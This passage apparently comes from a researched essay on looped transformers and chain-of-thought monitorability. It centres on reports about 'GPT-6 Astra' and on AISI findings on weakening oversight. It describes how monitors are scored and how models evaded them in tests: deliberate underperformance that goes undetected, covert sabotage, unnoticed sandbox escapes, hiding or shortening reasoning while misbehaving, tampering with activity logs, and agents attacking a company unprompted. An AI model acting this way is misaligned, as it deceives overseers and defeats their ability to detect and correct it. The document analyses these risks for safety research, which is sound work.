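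How a looped model stores its cache can make a much bigger difference. According to the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026), Ouro's developers tried a version that keeps only the last pass's keys and values for the tokens it has written. The first pass at a new token then reads results from the fourth pass at the previous token, which opens a route from late layers back to early ones. With 24 layers and four passes, each new token can add three passes, or 72 layers, to the longest chain, so after 1,000 tokens the chain can be about 72,000 layers long without passing through a word. A variant of Mixture-of-Recursions keeps the first pass's entries instead, which also saves memory but opens no such route, because later passes only read results from an earlier pass.

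Wang and colleagues write that their design adds no serial depth in the long run. This seems to contradict the last row of the table because they count chains of computation that pass through written tokens, and opaque serial depth does not. The full-bandwidth model still writes words, but it also has a second chain of computation that never passes through them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the chain of thought harder to monitor.

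The figure of 5.2 million is an upper limit, and the paper's own measurements suggest the model used far less. Three parallel passes over the finished text, without replaying every step, reproduced the model's cached keys and values to within about 1.2 percent, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.88 percent of positions. If a chain hundreds of steps long had carried essential results, three passes should not have been enough. The test covered only four solutions, averaging 420 tokens, from a small model that had never trained with more than three passes. A larger model that learned from its own long outputs might make more use of the chain.

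Designers are also increasing how much information models pass forward. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) passes forward the outputs of individual attention and feedforward parts as well as the final state.

### Reading the loops

The end of each pass is a natural place to inspect a looped model's states. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies the logit lens there, on tasks where every intermediate result corresponds to a token. Its experiments also change the states to check that the model uses the information the lens reads out.

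*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tracks how the states change across loops and reports that they often settle. When they do, the state after each layer approaches its own fixed value, so the model repeats the same cycle of states on every loop. Within each loop, the layers often go through much the same stages as those of an ordinary transformer. Once the states have settled, further loops use computation without changing them, so counting those loops as depth overstates how much reasoning the model does.

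*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that tokens in Geiping and colleagues' model settle after different numbers of loops, and that later tokens sometimes settle before earlier ones. The correlation between a token's position and the number of loops it took to settle was only 0.14. Loop 5 is therefore not necessarily the same stage of the work for every token.

There is mixed, depth-dependent evidence that the successive loops act as a silent chain of thought, with one step per loop, according to *LoopVL* (2026), which reviews this work. In October 2026, *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* still called the behaviour of these states "largely unexplored".

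Researchers testing Coconut read its continuous thoughts by comparing the vectors with tokens, which works when a thought stands for "rorpus" or an intermediate number. But Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the real advantage of such vectors may be that they can express intermediate results for which no word exists. The logit lens would probably miss those results. Wang and colleagues propose monitoring their model with probes instead, but a probe requires examples in which researchers already know what the state contains.

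## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over reasoning that does not reach the text

Most of the looped models whose internals researchers have examined are small or experimental. At the start of September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping, under the name recurrent depth, in GPT-6 Astra, a large commercial model it was about to release. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with a system card, a document describing the model's safety tests. In the card, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's researchers deny that looping is the reason.

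### The report and the replies

The Information's source said that OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique, according to a post that Marcus (2026) quotes in *Red Alert*. Safety researchers were still concerned. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless" in an interview for Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (2026). He pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could learn what had happened.

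Several researchers worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, replied to the company that others might take such designs further even if it did not.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said the company had limited looping so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. This implies that Astra loops to some extent, but they did not say how many layers repeat or how often. The amount matters because each extra pass adds to the model's opaque serial depth. Pachocki promised to give more detail about the architecture later. Raschka noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the looping, and in December draganover still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

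Some coverage made looping sound more drastic than it is. A looped model can write a chain of thought like any other model, because the loops happen between one token and the next, but Kahn writes that its only output in natural language is its final answer. Kahn also cites savings of 50 to 90 percent in computing power, while the closely matched comparison in *SMELT* found savings of 7 to 18 percent in training.

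### Testing whether a monitor can catch a model

To measure monitorability, researchers need runs in which they already know whether the model misbehaved. They might give a coding agent tasks it can complete honestly or by cheating, then check the finished code to see which it did. They then give each run to a monitor, usually another language model, without including the result. The monitor's recall is the share of cheating runs it flags.

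OpenAI used three kinds of monitor for Astra, according to passages from the system card in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the forum LessWrong. A CoT-only monitor sees the task and the chain of thought. An action-only monitor sees the task, the model's actions and its outputs. A full-context monitor, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, sees all of these. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 runs, and the CoT-only monitor catches 60, the action-only monitor 85 and the full-context monitor 95. If the next model writes less, the CoT-only figure might fall to 40 while the full-context figure falls only to 90. OpenAI could then truthfully report both that the chain of thought had become less informative and that its monitoring still worked.

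Scoring monitors by recall alone would favour one that flags every run. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides test sets and code for a metric called g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad runs that a monitor flags by the share of innocent runs that it clears. A monitor that flags 80 percent of the bad runs and clears 90 percent of the innocent ones scores 0.72, and one that flags every run scores 0. The release also includes a filter for tests that change the prompt and look for an effect, as the hint experiments do. The filter limits the influence of cases that are mostly noise.

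Ordinary tests estimate what a monitor would catch in everyday use, and the researchers do nothing to change what the model shows it. In adversarial tests, they give the model a reason to hide something, for example by telling it to complete a second, forbidden task without alerting the monitor. These tests estimate how much the model could conceal if it tried, which is useful to know in advance but is not evidence that it would try.

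### What changed from GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in ordinary tests, Astra was less likely on average than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The LessWrong commentary points out that monitorability stayed almost perfect or close to Sol's on some tests, and that the decline came mainly from tests involving destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. It suggests that written reasoning on these subjects could count against the model. Monitors that saw only actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models.

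Comparing the two models' recall is difficult because recall is measured only on runs in which a model misbehaves, and Astra misbehaves less often than Sol. Astra's remaining cases may be subtler, which would lower its recall even if it wrote as openly as Sol.

The adversarial results vary with the task and with what the monitor can see:

| Adversarial test | Result for Astra |
|---|---|
| Doing badly on a test on purpose | Evades even monitors built to look for this |
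| Sabotage during a coding task, with step-by-step guidance | Evades the CoT-only monitor up to about 10,000 tokens of reasoning, but much less beyond that; seldom evades close monitoring of its actions |
| The same, without guidance | Does much better than Sol, but gets past few monitors other than one that reports only the most urgent incidents |
| Escaping from a simulated sandbox | Often evades the CoT-only monitor when it reasons little; very seldom evades an action monitor |
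| Solving an unrelated maths problem on the side | The full-context monitor always notices |

OpenAI concluded from Astra's deliberate underperformance that it probably could not reliably catch the model doing this covertly. Unlike Sol, Astra also sometimes tried to evade monitoring when it knew only that a monitor was present. Its chain of thought became disproportionately short when it was doing something it shouldn't. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, replied that in practice the company's monitors also have access to the model's actions and still work reliably.

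The maths test matters most for OpenAI's overall assessment. The company found no evidence that Astra can do steganographic reasoning, hiding the steps it needs inside ordinary text about something else. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. The commentary objects that a model may need to write out its reasoning for a task without having to write anything incriminating. For example, someone plotting a revolution can use a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as it contains only details such as train times. I think this objection is sound for plans whose steps look ordinary, but weaker when the steps look suspicious. Detection was also easier in the maths test because the monitor was looking specifically for a hidden maths problem.

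OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The commentary objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's alignment comes from reading the chain of thought. A model that writes less can produce fewer flags without behaving any better, so evidence from its actions is more convincing here than evidence from what it wrote.

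### Control over the chain of thought

Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is a model's ability to control properties of its chain of thought in ways that make it harder to monitor. It is hard to give a model a realistic reason to hide something in a test, so OpenAI measures how well models follow harmless instructions about their reasoning. It may ask a model to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

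In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of this control in 13 reasoning models, using a suite of more than 13,000 tasks. No leading model scored above 15.4 percent, and the lowest score was 0.1 percent. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction about that reasoning, but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced it. When a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 was trained on maths with reinforcement learning, its score fell by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk yet, but planned to report it for each new model as an early warning.

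The warning came within six months. The system card compares chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Short reasoning is easier to control, so holding the length fixed makes this a fair comparison. The comparison may understate the change, because Astra can also do the same work in fewer tokens.

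Following such an instruction is very different from hiding a plan, since a model can describe sabotage entirely in lowercase letters. Avoiding keywords is closer to concealment, but the researcher chooses the keywords, while a model hiding a plan would have to decide for itself what to omit. Astra's control over its reasoning was also oddly one-sided. On tests of hacking, its reasoning revealed less when it was prompted to be less monitorable than when it was prompted to be more monitorable, but the latter prompt didn't raise monitorability above its usual level.

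The November study by OpenAI attributes rising controllability to reinforcement learning and training on text from other models. Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on OLMo in March. The two results may be compatible, because OLMo's reinforcement learning covered only maths, while commercial models are also trained to use tools and to work with people and other agents.

### Four explanations for less informative text

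In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) described reading the chain of thought as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its alignment training generalizes. The company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make that reasoning look acceptable. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was nevertheless "progressively diminishing" for three reasons: models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers do have to supervise; they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning; and better pretraining lets them do more without written reasoning.

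The reasons given for Astra's lower monitorability do not include looping. Pachocki had written on X, addressing readers of The Information, that monitoring might get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Korbak also ruled out architecture, as well as direct training pressure on the reasoning text, and attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence.

Better pretraining accounts for part of the change, since OpenAI's November study links lower perplexity to stronger reasoning without written steps. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because Astra's no-CoT time horizon is far above Greenblatt's trend. The LessWrong commentary gave 5 to 9 minutes as the horizon expected from Astra's general abilities, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated 30. AISI warned that it had little time for testing and that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training,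 which would inflate the estimate. Testing Astra on new problems would settle whether it had. Researchers could then compare Astra with earlier models of known perplexity to see how much of the gap remains.

Looping is an obvious possible explanation for the rest. The November study found that some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps, but how much they contributed in Astra is unknown. OpenAI could test this by training two models on the same data to the same perplexity, one with loops and one without. Switching off the loops in Astra would be a poor test, because a model run with fewer passes than it had in training can fail for reasons unrelated to reasoning. An extra pass also gives a model more computation per token, but there is no obvious reason why this would raise its control over the words it writes from 16 to 61 percent.

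**Fewer failed attempts** would be the most innocent explanation. A stronger model is more often right the first time, so it writes fewer dead ends and a monitor has less to read. In late 2025, OpenAI found that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller model could match a larger one by reasoning for longer, and was then easier to monitor, but used more computing. Astra fits this pattern in ordinary tests, where it uses fewer tokens but still reveals enough when it reasons at length. However, fewer mistakes should shorten harmless and forbidden work equally, so they can't explain why Astra's reasoning shrinks disproportionately when it misbehaves and has information that it is being monitored. Comparing Astra and Sol on problems that both solve at the first attempt would show how much of the general shortening remains when neither model has failed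 attempts to write out.

Reinforcement learning is the best candidate to explain the rise in control, since Astra's control increased during training. OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on the reasoning text, but pressure may reach it indirectly, through the messages and tool calls that Pachocki describes. According to the commentary, pretraining text also now contains many discussions of how AI companies read their models' reasoning, which OpenAI's explanations leave out. Developers could measure controllability in saved versions of the model from before, during and after reinforcement learning, and repeat the training with those discussions removed.

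These explanations can all be partly true. Pretraining and looping mainly affect what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, while reinforcement learning mainly affects what it does write. Korbak's "jump in intelligence" covers both, but a developer couldn't tell from it which change in training they would have to undo.

### Similar changes at other companies

In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI systems might weaken. AISI then tracked these changes in the models it tested before release. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

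Without writing out steps, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. No model AISI tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI measured this only when it told the models to do it, and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

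Another test covered action monitoring, which OpenAI would fall back on if the reasoning became uninformative. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The newest model AISI tested, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32 percent. AISI did not disclose its developer.

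The 45 percent figure excludes refusals, and Mythos refused in 64 percent of its runs. About 36 of every 100 runs were therefore real attempts, and 16 ended in an unnoticed escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. The result is better evidence of the risk of weak sandboxes than of how the released model would behave.

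In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity. Their reasoning was transparent in those cases, however, and the evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered it.

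The spread across companies suggests that looping is not the only cause. Nothing suggests that Astra's architecture could have affected Claude or Gemini, although their developers keep their designs secret and might use similar techniques. This argument does not apply to the jump in maths without written steps, where Astra did far better than every model AISI had tested before it.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute also warns that monitors limited to records of actions or to written reasoning may reliably catch less misbehaviour in future. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls oversight "ever more critical", since developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as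 intended. OpenAI is working on monitors that read a model's hidden states, and Pachocki sees promise in combining them with chain-of-thought monitoring. Such monitors would have to detect intentions as well as the single words and numbers that researchers can already recover.

### What companies could disclose

Pachocki, Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research co-wrote a 2025 position paper with Korbak and others. They urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability and, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, to evaluate monitorability and report the results. Under a European Union code of practice, developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

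The system card meets part of the request by giving results for both monitorability and controllability, but it is less helpful to an outsider who wants to know why they changed. Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications. draganover wants companies to publish no-CoT time horizons next to their perplexity scores, as OpenAI has done. Anthropic has released perplexity scores too.

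A useful disclosure would also cover architecture. A company could state its model's opaque serial depth as a multiple of a public model's, as Sheffield and colleagues suggest, without revealing the design. If Astra's depth were 1.2 times that of a comparable ordinary transformer, the alarm about its loops would look exaggerated, while a figure of 20 times would make OpenAI's reassurances much harder to accept. Because depth shows only what the architecture allows, the company would also have to report how well the model performs in tests without written steps.

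Outsiders can't easily check that second number for Astra, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a mode where the model answers without reasoning. The company doesn't think the mode is worth offering, but it could give independent testers access, as it did with AISI. Even then, the score might be too low. Astra can deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors detecting it, at least when told to, and a test of silent reasoning produces no chain of thought to check for signs of this.
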